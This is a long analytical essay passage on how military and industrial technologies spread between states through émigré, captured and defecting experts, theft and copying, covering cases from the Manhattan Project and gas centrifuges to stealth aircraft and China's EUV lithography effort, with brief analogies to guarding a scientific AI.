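A government can control the sale of a machine more easily than it can control the people who know how to make it. Experts who move to another country can answer questions that documents don't cover. They also remember which methods failed, information rarely found in published papers, and they can train others to work without them.

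Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers about the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, yet other laboratories often needed one of his students to build their own. Judgement takes even longer to acquire. American weapons laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good bomb designer, and at the height of the Cold War only about 50 people had reached that level.

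### Expulsion and flight

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish academics from German universities. Hans Bethe, who later worked at Los Alamos, lost his post at Tübingen that year. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) puts the number of German Jewish émigrés at roughly 133,000, including about 2,400 academics.

Two refugees at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, helped start the British bomb programme. In March 1940 they calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than most physicists had assumed, and their memorandum led Britain to set up the MAUD committee. Frisch had time to think about uranium partly because the authorities barred him from radar work as an enemy alien. He and Peierls probably brought the Allied effort forward, although other British physicists were studying the same question and might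 soon have reached the same answer.

Moser, Voena and Waldinger measured what émigré chemists contributed as a group, which individual stories like this can't show. They studied chemists because chemical inventions usually lead to patents, whereas governments kept much of the physicists' work secret. They compared American inventors' patenting before and after 1933 in the émigré chemists' fields and in those of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, and according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014), it stayed high into the 1950s.

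Because the émigrés might have worked in fields that were already growing in America, Moser and colleagues also used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933. The Nazis chose whom to dismiss for reasons unrelated to American industry, so these fields should not have been about to grow there anyway. The researchers again found a substantial increase.

Most of the growth came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to their fields. Inventors who already worked there did not become more productive. This suggests that much of an expert's value lies in attracting and teaching other people, a benefit that a rival does not get from a stolen document. But chemical patents do not show how many months the émigré physicists saved the Manhattan Project.

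The United States later drove out one of its own experts, Qian Xuesen, who had come from China in 1935 and helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials accused him of having been a communist, which he denied, and withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, they detained him and kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They deported him in September 1955, after talks in which China agreed to free captured American airmen.

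The wait did little good, because Qian's main contribution was to teach and organise. In 1956 he became head of China's new missile research academy, where he gave introductory lectures to graduates who had never worked on a missile. The Soviet Union also supplied missiles and advisers from 1957, and other Chinese scientists returned from the West. China launched a copy of a Soviet missile in November 1960 and succeeded with its own design in June 1964. Qian probably brought the 1964 success forward, since a new programme gains a lot from someone who knows what to teach first, but it's impossible to say by how much because the Soviet help arrived at almost the same time.

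### Capture

Germany ended World War II as the only country with a long-range ballistic missile, the V-2, and both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted its designers. The United States took Wernher von Braun and about 120 of his colleagues and kept them together. For about five years they did little more than launch captured V-2s and advise American engineers. The US Army then had them develop the Redstone missile, and a modified Redstone launched the first American satellite in 1958. Von Braun's group later led development of the rocket that took people to the Moon.

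The Soviet Union got fewer of the leading designers and trusted them less. In October 1946 its soldiers put more than 2,000 German specialists in many fields on trains to the east. Most of the rocket specialists ended up on an island in Lake Seliger, under the engineer Helmut Gröttrup. They helped test V-2s in 1947, and when the first rockets flew off course, German specialists traced the fault. But the Soviet government kept them out of its secret programme, asked them for designs it never built, and had sent most of them home by 1953.

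Soviet engineers had meanwhile learned how the V-2 worked by rebuilding it, and they flew their own copy in 1948. In 1957 they launched an intercontinental missile and a satellite before the United States did. American engineers developed Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, largely without von Braun's group. The captured Germans gave both countries an early start, but neither depended on them for long to build missiles. They mattered more to the American space programme, which gained a team that had already worked together for years.

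Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, brought the West a technology that was much easier to carry, the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it at high speed. In 1946, as a Soviet prisoner of war, he joined a group that was developing centrifuges under the German physicist Max Steenbeck. The Manhattan Project had favoured centrifuges at first but left the work to a single laboratory, at the University of Virginia, and gave up in 1944 when the laboratory could not make them run well enough. According to *Zippe’s Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012), American officials concluded that centrifuges were not worth the effort. They had ruled out a method that worked, as had the German physicists who mismeasured graphite.

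Steenbeck's group solved the problem in the early 1950s with a few clever changes that needed no special materials. The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956, and at a meeting in Amsterdam the next year he was astonished to find how far behind the West was. The Soviets had not let him take any notes, but, as he recalled in The Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, "I had it in my head." (Wellerstein writes that Zippe won an early release by offering to help the Soviets sell centrifuges in Europe, which is hard to reconcile with their refusal to let him take notes.)

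Zippe rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia in 1958 and 1959, apparently without any secrecy. American officials tried to classify the technology in 1960 but could not stop scientists in Europe from working on it. By then Zippe had also recorded his knowledge in a 1960 report. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* notes that Iraqi scientists later used the report's specifications.

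Zippe's case is the best example of one person changing when other countries got a technology. He had not invented the centrifuge alone, since Encyclopedia.pub puts Steenbeck's group at 60 to 100 people at its largest, but he remembered what they had found. His arrival may have saved the West only a few years, though. Wellerstein reports the historian Scott Kemp's view that the solutions relied on engineering older than the Manhattan Project, so someone else could have found them. At least twenty countries have since built or acquired centrifuges. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) takes this history as evidence that even developing countries may now be able to make nuclear weapons.

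### Defection and theft

A famous defection can have little effect on a weapons programme. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian physicist, worked on reactors in Canada during the war and then at Harwell, Britain's nuclear research centre. He disappeared with his family in September 1950 and reappeared in public in the Soviet Union in 1955. Many people assumed he had taken atomic secrets with him, and it remains uncertain whether he had spied before he left. But the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb when he defected, and he worked mainly on particle physics for the rest of his career.

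Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers, probably did more for Soviet technology. During the war they passed details of radar and other military electronics to the Soviets through Julius Rosenberg's spy ring. They vanished in 1950 as the FBI closed in, worked in Czechoslovakia, and moved to Leningrad in 1956 under the names Joseph Berg and Philip Staros. Their laboratory developed small computers, including one for submarines. In 1962 they persuaded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to back a centre for microelectronics, which became the city of Zelenograd, near Moscow.

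Barr and Sarant lost much of their influence after Khrushchev fell from power in 1964. Some Soviet officials also wanted a microelectronics centre, so the country might have built one without the two men, though perhaps later. Even with these experienced American engineers and a new city, Soviet microelectronics remained far behind the West's. They could show the industry where to start, but it still lacked the thousands of skilled people and the suppliers that Western companies had.

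Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company whose centrifuges derived partly from Zippe's. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, Khan offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister. He left the Netherlands in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and information about suppliers, and the next year he took charge of his own enrichment laboratory.

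The suppliers were probably as valuable as the designs, because Pakistan could buy parts it could not yet make. Pakistan had started work on enrichment before Khan came home, but he probably saved it several years. He still needed a large organisation and Chinese help.

Dennis thinks the weapon design China supplied in about 1982 did little to speed up Pakistan's program, because Pakistani engineers still had to learn how to build the weapon. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990, which seems to support Dennis. But Pakistan may have delayed assembly for political reasons, so the eight-year gap does not show how long the engineering took.

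Khan's network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, until Western governments exposed it in 2003 and 2004. How much a customer gained from the same knowledge depended on its own engineers. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete, ready-to-use system, but Libya had few people who could run one and left much of the equipment in its crates. Iran had many more engineers and eventually ran thousands of centrifuges.

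Other defectors gave away secrets that their new hosts did not want to copy. In September 1976 Viktor Belenko, a Soviet pilot, flew a MiG-25 fighter to Japan. American analysts had feared that it was fast and agile. When American and Japanese specialists took it apart, they found a heavy steel aircraft that was very fast but had limited range and turned poorly. Belenko could also tell them how Soviet pilots trained and which limits they observed in flight, which they could not have learned from the aircraft alone. The United States could then assess its rival better, and the Soviet Union had to redesign the MiG-25's electronics.

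Vladimir Pasechnik revealed a whole Soviet biological weapons programme when he defected to Britain in October 1989, during a visit to Paris. He ran a Leningrad institute that belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed the weapons in violation of a 1972 treaty. Western intelligence had suspected such work, especially after an anthrax outbreak near a Soviet military laboratory in 1979, but Pasechnik gave an insider's account. Britain and the United States then pressed the Soviet leadership privately and obtained visits to some of the sites.

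Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992, changed his name to Ken Alibek, and described a much larger programme than Pasechnik had. Some specialists dispute his more alarming claims, but both men said the programme was huge and illegal. Tens of thousands of people had worked in it, and Pasechnik's defection alone made continued denial very difficult. A custodian who hopes to hide the existence of a scientific AI should probably expect the same problem.

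### The engineers who left ASML

China's attempt to build an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine is the most important current case. These machines print the circuits on the most advanced chips, including those that run AI. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially, and export controls have kept it from selling any to China.

According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team of former ASML engineers finished a prototype in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype generated extreme-ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The account relies largely on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and the Chinese government did not comment.

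Recruiters looked for Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML, because they had the knowledge and fewer professional ties. A national drive to attract semiconductor experts offered signing bonuses starting at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000). One recruit received an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues who were also using false names. Lawsuits did little to protect ASML. It won $845 million in 2019 from a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing.

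The people who spoke to Reuters said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. That is plausible, but the wider effort also involves thousands of engineers at Huawei and other companies and institutes, and its buyers have salvaged parts from older ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed earn bonuses.

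By late October 2026 there was still no report of a working chip from the prototype. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade. The newest Chinese announcement is about a different project, a light source from the start-up Langdao Silex. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* gives its claimed output as just over 15 watts, compared with the roughly 500 watts that commercial machines need. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the company exhibited the light source without switching it on, so nobody outside the company has confirmed the claimed output.

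American officials have also suspected that China has a complete ASML machine. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary raised this with the company, which denied it. ASML pointed out that its EUV machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing. The American government has published no evidence, and the experts' long forecasts would make less sense if China had a working machine to study.

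Forecasts for the Chinese machine differ partly because they refer to different milestones. The government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) treats the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of large-scale commercial use. The forecasts for working chips and for commercial use could both be right, since making a few chips under controlled conditions is much easier than making millions reliably.

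ASML took 18 years to get from its first working prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips in 2019. At that pace China would reach commercial chips in 2043. It could well be faster, because ASML has already shown which approach works and China's recruits know many of the ones that failed. But even if China succeeded in the late 2030s, it would be almost 20 years behind ASML. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, calls the likelihood of major Chinese competition "pretty low" in Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026), though he has a commercial reason to say so.

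The recruits also mainly know ASML's part of the work. The German company Zeiss makes the machine's extremely precise mirrors, and the people who spoke to Reuters blamed the prototype's poor performance largely on the lack of comparable optics. "Even ASML could not build an EUV machine without Zeiss," Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean specialist, told The Korea Herald.

### When one person was enough

Klaus Fuchs worked in Britain after 1946, while the Soviet Union had to rely on the information he passed to its agents. Yet Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union. Having an expert on staff evidently mattered less than starting early and spending heavily.

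One person seems to speed up a country's progress mainly when the country lacks a piece of knowledge he can carry in his head and already has the people and factories to use it. American and European laboratories could build centrifuges as soon as Zippe explained what they had been doing wrong. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML buys from about 5,100 suppliers, so no engineer can know more than a small part of it. China needed a team of veterans even to build a crude prototype. Khan's case falls between these two, because what he brought saved Pakistan years but was not enough to finish the work.

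Like the monopolies, the famous cases are a biased sample, because many other scientists and engineers changed countries without noticeably speeding anything up.

Governments have tried to reduce the damage by making people wait before they leave. The United States held Qian for five years, and the Soviet Union usually kept German nuclear specialists away from secret work for some time before sending them home. Zippe's knowledge was still ahead of the West's when he was released, because Western research on centrifuges had made little progress. Waiting makes a secret less valuable only if the field advances in the meantime. It might protect a scientific AI better than it protected the centrifuge, as long as AI methods keep changing quickly, but a former employee could still train a rival's staff.

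## Stealth aircraft: why copying took decades

The United States had stealth aircraft in service about 34 years before China did. Few guarded technologies have spread so slowly despite leaking so much. Some of the theory was public from the start, and over the years China obtained wreckage from a stealth aircraft, help from an American engineer and a vast quantity of stolen files.

### A Soviet theory in American hands

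A radar sends out radio waves and detects the ones that an aircraft reflects back. Designers can shape the aircraft to reflect most of the waves in other directions and cover it with materials that absorb some of the rest. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) explains that the shape matters more than the materials.

The reduction has to be enormous to be useful. If $\sigma$ is the aircraft's radar cross-section, which measures how large it appears to a radar, then the range $R$ at which the radar can detect it follows

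$$R \propto \sigma^{1/4}$$

Halving an aircraft's radar cross-section shortens the range at which radar can detect it by only 16%. In 1974 the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set out to cut that range to a tenth, which meant cutting the cross-section to a ten-thousandth.

Part of the theory American designers needed came from Moscow. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, had found a way to fill gaps in the existing theory of how objects scatter radar waves. A Soviet physicist explained how to reduce reflections in a scientific journal in 1962, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). American designers learned of Ufimtsev's work through an Air Force programme that translated Soviet technical papers, and those at Northrop in particular saw it as a breakthrough. Ufimtsev had been keeping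 up with unclassified American papers.

The Soviet Union had the theory first but built no stealth aircraft with it. American designers could do more with the theory because they could draw on earlier American research and engineering. Since the 1950s the Air Force had paid for university research on radar scattering and built test ranges that could measure very faint reflections. Aerospace companies had written computer programs to calculate the reflections from a given shape. The Air Force and NASA had also spent over a decade developing fly-by-wire, in which computers adjust the aircraft's controls faster than a pilot could.

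### From the demonstrator to the Gulf War

Lockheed's small demonstrator, Have Blue, first flew in December 1977, 20 months after the company got the contract. The production version, the F-117, flew in 1981 and entered service two years later. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, who had founded Lockheed's secret design office, the Skunk Works, thought its shape was too inefficient ever to fly, and without fly-by-wire it couldn't have. Lockheed's managers had to put radar specialists explicitly in charge to overcome resistance from engineers who had always designed aircraft around airflow.

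The Pentagon gave its stealth work the highest level of secrecy in 1976, but Westwick reports that Soviet officials knew of it by 1975 from reading American trade magazines. The CIA didn't entirely mind such leaks, because the press mixed fact with fantasy. Published figures for the radar cross-section of the B-2 stealth bomber ranged from five square metres to a millionth of a square metre. The government admitted in 1980 that it was developing stealth, and it revealed the F-117 in November 1988. On 17 January 1991, F-117s opened the Gulf War with an attack on Baghdad. Iraq's radars could not detect them, and Iraq shot none down during the war.

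### What leaked, and when

| Leak | Date | What rivals obtained |
|---|---|---|
| F-117 lost over Serbia | March 1999 | Wreckage of an aircraft designed in the 1970s |
| Noshir Gowadia | 2003–05 | Design help with a cruise missile's exhaust nozzle |
| Intrusions into Pentagon servers | 2007, 2009 and 2011 | About 50 terabytes, including stealth fighter designs |
| Su Bin and two hackers | 2008–14 | Data on the F-22 and F-35 fighters and the C-17 transport |

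Gowadia, an American engineer who had worked on the B-2's propulsion at Northrop, helped China design a nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder to detect. An American judge sentenced him to 32 years in prison in 2011. Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman living in Canada, told hackers in China which companies and files to target and translated some of what they took. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

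The dates help explain why these leaks did not quickly produce an equal of the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. According to Janes, a defence intelligence company, China began developing its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and settled the design in 2008. Most of Su Bin's thefts and two of the three Pentagon intrusions came too late to influence its basic shape, though they could have helped with later improvements. The F-117 wreck came early enough, but it showed only Lockheed's flat-panelled approach, not the curved surfaces Northrop used for the later B-2. Gowadia helped with only one part of a missile.

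A wreck also can't show how workers achieved the necessary precision. On the F-117, three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface were enough to spoil its stealth. Some of the absorbing materials changed their properties with temperature, pressure and humidity. Johnson had said that the Soviet Union could not have built an earlier Lockheed aircraft, the SR-71, even from the blueprints, because Soviet workers could not cut, shape and weld the titanium.

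### The argument that complexity defeats copying

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) develops a general theory from such examples. It argues that around 1900 a follower could copy a leader's weapons faster and more cheaply than the leader had invented them, but that this advantage has steadily shrunk because weapons are far more complex. Scholars of international relations had mostly taken the advantage for granted. Gilli and Gilli count hundreds of components in a combat aircraft of the 1930s and 300,000 in one of the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 on 1.7 million and the F-35 on 5.6 million. Each added component can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

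A state copying a modern military aircraft needs a far more advanced industry of its own than earlier copiers did before it can use foreign knowledge. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce, a car maker, was producing an excellent aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. A modern car maker could not do this, because stealth coatings and supersonic engines require laboratories, machine tools and skills that civilian industry does not need.

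The knowledge has also become harder to transfer, because more of it is tacit and no individual knows more than a fraction of the whole. Lockheed used about 50 engineers to design the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. In an interview with Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat, Mauro Gilli said that stolen designs may be out of date and may not explain how to fit the components together or make the materials.

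Gilli and Gilli test the theory by comparing two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with turbine engines and a main armament of only heavy guns, which made every older battleship obsolete. Germany had been building advanced warships for little more than a decade. Its navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, had ignored early intelligence about the new type and obstructed German research on turbines. Germany still had comparable ships within three to five years, and by 1910–11 its companies were making turbines as good as Britain's. When the fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shells hit, compared with 2.45% of British ones.

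China's J-20 took about 20 years from program start to service, roughly as long as the F-22, even though China should have found imitation easier. Its economy and military budget grew much faster than Germany's had, Western aerospace companies built factories there, Russia taught its workers to assemble modern fighters, and its hackers had the American files. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 clearly inferior in 2019. The small wings near its nose and the shape of its sides and rear made it easier to detect, and its engines were too weak for sustained supersonic flight without burning a lot of fuel.

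Gilli and Gilli also found that copying had saved China little money. Estimates put a J-20 at $100–120 million and an F-22 at about $143 million. They call this a saving of 14–20%, but these prices imply 16–30%. The price of a finished aircraft is also a poor measure of how much research the copier avoided.

Even the United States would have found it expensive to copy its own stealth fighter. It stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and a later Air Force study put the cost of restarting production at $10 billion, although the country had all the drawings and most of the experience. But much of that money would presumably have gone on new tooling and suppliers, so the estimate shows that production is hard to resume, not necessarily that the knowledge is hard to acquire.

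### Objections to the theory

Germany and China did not start equally far behind, which weakens the comparison. In 1906 Krupp's six-inch armour was about as effective as British eight-inch armour, and Germany's chemical industry helped it make better shells. China in the late 1990s had experience producing only Soviet combat aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Germany may have caught up faster because it was already nearly level, regardless of how complex the ship was.

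The Soviet copy of the B-29 is also a problem for the theory. Tupolev's engineers reproduced about 105,000 parts in under two years, so the number of parts can't be the main obstacle. Precision and software are more convincing explanations, since slightly thicker aluminium did the B-29 copy little harm, while a slightly raised screw could ruin an F-117's stealth.

In The Diplomat (2019), the political scientist Robert Farley argued that export controls and intellectual property law have probably helped to hold China back. Governments would hardly need export controls if complexity were enough to stop rivals. He also criticized the theory's limited treatment of the arms trade. A country that can buy a fighter has less reason to learn how to make one. Both points suggest that complexity caused only part of the delay.

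Farley also objected that the *Dreadnought*, unlike the F-22, was an architectural innovation, meaning a new arrangement of existing components, which a rival with similar components could copy quickly. The objection has some merit, although Germany also had to master turbines and long-range gunnery. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat that the physics of stealth had been public for decades and that China and Russia had examined the F-117 wreck, yet the United States was still ahead.

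The article attacked the assumptions of several scholars, including Michael Horowitz, another political scientist. He had written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and that closer links with commercial industry might make military technology "lootable". Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) continued the debate over imitation by rising powers in *Correspondence*, published in International Security.

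The most common objection, Mauro Gilli told Gady, was that a state with enough political will finds a way. He replied that China had worked on this type of engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on engines in a decade, but its best one still exploded in ground tests and nobody could work out why. That was a good answer in 2019. It showed that money could not speed up the work very much, though it did not show that China would fail.

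### China's stealth fighters since 2019

*The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, published in January 2026 by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that in 2020 China had about 50 J-20s, which were still technologically immature, and was building about 20 a year. By mid-2025 it had about 300 in service, and by the end of that year it was reportedly building an upgraded version, which RUSI calls mature, at a rate of 120 a year. RUSI expects about 1,000 by 2030.

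Outsiders make these estimates, partly from serial numbers in photographs. *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) cites an estimate by Andreas Rupprecht, a longtime observer of Chinese military aviation, that China had received about 500 J-20s by mid-2026. That looks a little high, since RUSI's figures would give about 420 in service by then. Even the lower number is more than twice the 185 F-22s that the United States has left, though the United States also flies several hundred F-35s.

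Engines took longer. China has replaced the J-20's Russian engines with its own, and The Aviationist (2025) reported in September that the more powerful WS-15, whose failures the Gillis had described, was in or just short of serial production. The WS-15 may still not match the best Western engines in performance or turbine blade materials. The Gillis were right that engines would be slow to copy, since China took about four decades to reach this point. But an anonymous source they quoted in 2019 had seen "no fundamental solution" to the WS-15's problems, and Chinese engineers had it at or near serial production only about six years later.

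Their broader forecast, that China would not erode American superiority "any time soon", has proved less accurate. RUSI considers Chinese air power a fundamentally greater threat than it was in 2020. China is also producing a smaller stealth fighter, the J-35A, and in December 2024 it began testing two tailless designs. These do not closely resemble any American fighter in service, which suggests that China did not develop them mainly by copying. FlightGlobal reports that the Pentagon thinks they could be operational by 2035.

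Testimony given in 2014 to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, anticipated this better. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* argued that foreign technology was improving Chinese weapons because Chinese factories had become good enough to use it. It underestimated the trouble with engines, but it was right that Chinese industry was already acquiring the capacity that the Gillis thought would take so long to build.

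Whether the J-20 equals the F-22 is still unknown. The J-20 has never flown in combat, and nobody outside China has published a reliable measurement of its radar cross-section. General Kenneth Wilsbach, who commanded American air forces in the Pacific, said in 2022 that it was "not anything to lose a lot of sleep over", but China has built most of its J-20s since then. Another American general, Doug Wickert, predicted in early 2025 that by 2027 China would have twelve modern fighters for every one the United States bases in the western Pacific, and five stealth fighters for every three. With that advantage in numbers, a somewhat worse aircraft may still be good enough.

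The Gillis were more clearly wrong about drones, a simpler technology. In 2019 Mauro Gilli thought predictions of imminent drone wars had come to look "surreal". Russia now launches hundreds of small attack drones at Ukraine in combined salvos with missiles. This could still fit their theory, since a cheap drone is much easier to make than a stealth fighter, but the attacks show that a rival can do a great deal of damage without copying the most advanced weapon.

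### Other reasons for the delay

Roughly 15 years of the 34-year lag passed before China tried to build a stealth aircraft. The F-117 entered service in 1983, and the J-20 programme began in the late 1990s. During the Cold War China's leaders had given military aviation less attention than missiles and warships, and the country probably could not have built a stealth fighter in the 1980s anyway. Chinese engineers spent closer to 20 years on the problem. The F-22 programme took equally long, but the Americans who built it started from a much higher level, so copying may have saved the Chinese several years.

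The Soviet Union, the rival best placed to catch up, collapsed only eight years after the F-117 entered service. It had Ufimtsev, an experienced aircraft industry and spies looking for a way into the American companies. Its military theorists had grasped sooner than the Pentagon that stealth and precision weapons together could transform war. Russia inherited the industry but lacked the money. In 2020, FlightGlobal reported that RUSI thought Russia unlikely to recover areas of advantage it had lost to China. Without the collapse, a Soviet stealth fighter might have appeared a decade or more before the J-20. But the Soviet Union had known about the American programme for 16 years before it broke up and had fielded nothing similar, so the collapse can't fully explain the delay.

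For most of that time, the Soviet Union could reasonably improve its air defences instead of copying stealth. American interest in stealth had grown partly because Soviet-made missiles destroyed so many American-made aircraft in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. A country that mainly fears attack from the air gains more from detecting stealth aircraft than from owning them. Long-wavelength radars can help detect them because an aircraft's shape hides it less well at those wavelengths, although these radars locate aircraft less precisely.

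Russia still depends heavily on this approach. RUSI judges that Russia's ground-based defences would threaten NATO's air power far more than its fighters would. Gilli and Gilli argue, however, that countermeasures can only cancel a rival's advantage, and that a state with wider ambitions needs aircraft of its own. China's choices support this argument. It has invested heavily in missiles but still builds stealth fighters by the hundred, presumably because it wants to operate far from its own coast.

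If a scientific AI produced one particular weapon, its custodian's rivals could also try to counter that weapon rather than imitate, and they wouldn't need the AI to do so. A system that could be put to work on a new problem every month would be much harder to counter, and rivals would have more reason to want one themselves.

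## What slows a rival who already has the secret

The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by October 1945 but took almost four more years to test one. A rival in that position may still lack a raw material, practical skill, a well-run organisation or money. The holder of a technology can make some of these shortages worse.

### Uranium

In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint agency, the Combined Development Trust, to buy uranium ore, chiefly from the Belgian Congo. By the end of the war the two countries controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, according to Ord. Most of the major powers found enough uranium for their wartime work fairly easily, but the Soviet Union and Japan were badly short of it. As Germany collapsed, American and Soviet forces raced to seize the German stock. Kurchatov later said that the uranium the Soviets found there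 let them start their first plutonium reactor about a year earlier.

The supply of plutonium probably determined the date of the first Soviet test, so starting the reactor a year earlier should have brought the test forward by much of a year, though not necessarily a full year. If so, captured uranium saved the Soviet programme almost as much time as its spies did, by the lower estimates.

The ore policy could only delay the Soviet Union. Low-grade ore is too common for anyone to have controlled it in the long run, as Ord points out, and a government that doesn't care about cost can mine it. The policy also gave its planners false confidence, as the CIA's mistaken forecasts showed.

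### Skill that documents do not carry

The best-known argument about tacit knowledge and the bomb is in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995). They argue that if the experienced designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. Physics textbooks would survive, but a country starting again would have to reinvent much of the work.

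Mackenzie and Spinardi report in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the American plutonium bomb, and both took longer than the Manhattan Project had taken to invent it, even though some British scientists had worked on the original. American designers insisted in interviews that computer programs of up to a million lines could not replace their judgement.

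Dennis adds an example in which secrecy played no part. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, whose staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one did not knock over the tower that held the device. But the Livermore designers were trying new materials and methods, which partly explains the failures.

The Soviet Union and Britain were slow to copy the atomic bomb, but the total time doesn't show how much of the delay came from missing skill. Both countries had to build an industry to produce plutonium, and the Soviet Union had to do so in a country wrecked by war, as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge.

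The success of the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment also counts against the stronger version of the argument. However, they never had to build their design, and much of the skill in question is needed for building. Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that their findings do not rule out people making a crude device fairly quickly if they are willing to take short cuts. Their argument is therefore stronger for advanced weapons than for a rival's first bomb.

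Tacit knowledge can also matter less as a technology matures. When biologists began using the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine and learn to operate it. Dennis concludes that a weapons programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack of it is unlikely to stop a determined state.

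States have usually acquired the skill by training their own people. Physics Today reports that nearly every successful nuclear state sent scientists abroad in its early years, often to civilian laboratories, then brought them home to teach others. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board.

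After the Cold War, American officials feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would move to hostile states, so they paid some to stay in Russia. No mass exodus occurred, but Russia trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. Governments gave much less attention to foreigners coming to learn.

### Why later nuclear programmes took longer

Hymans (2012) argues in *Botching the Bomb* that later nuclear programmes often failed because of their own internal problems, even though equipment and information became easier to get after the 1960s. By his count, every dedicated weapons project that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, and those three took about 17 years on average.

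Hymans blames bad management. In The Diplomat (2012), he explains that most of the early projects belonged to states with professional bureaucracies, where scientists and engineers could work to high standards. Most later ones belonged to what he calls neo-patrimonial states, where officials depend on a ruler's favour and politics overrides technical judgement. All rulers are tempted to interfere, but he expects professional bureaucracies to cope with interference much better, according to a roundtable on his book from ISSF, a forum for international security scholars.

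His case studies include Iraq, Yugoslavia and Argentina. According to Carnegie Endowment's (2013) summary of these cases, programmes are more likely to fail when nobody organises them around specific, realistic goals. The Iraqi project was making slow progress in the 1980s until Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, took it over.

The slowdown is real, but management can't explain all of it. The nonproliferation treaty came into force in 1970, the year Hymans uses to divide his cases. After that, states that wanted a bomb often had to work in secret, and some faced sanctions or attack, as Iraq did when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Hymans accepts that export controls have had some effect in recent years. The comparison also depends on which projects he calls dedicated. Germany and Japan worked on a bomb during the Second World War and failed, so he evidently leaves them out of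 the early group.

The Soviet programme doesn't fit his theory well, because its scientists worked under threat of arrest. A proven design and almost unlimited resources may have made up for the fear. North Korea, which has one of the most politicised governments in the world, also succeeded, but it took decades.

Hymans suggested in his subtitle that Iran's programme might fail as well. The programme began in the mid-1980s, and Israeli intelligence at one point gave 2015 or 2016 as the earliest date for a bomb, but Iran did not build one in those years. Iran had also suffered sabotage and sanctions, and in 2015 it agreed to limit its enrichment, so this only weakly supports his view.

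Still, his theory fits the fact that programmes slowed down while the equipment got easier to obtain, which technology alone cannot explain. The holder of a technology can't rely on such a slowdown, because it doesn't control how well its rivals govern themselves.

### What a rival can afford and absorb

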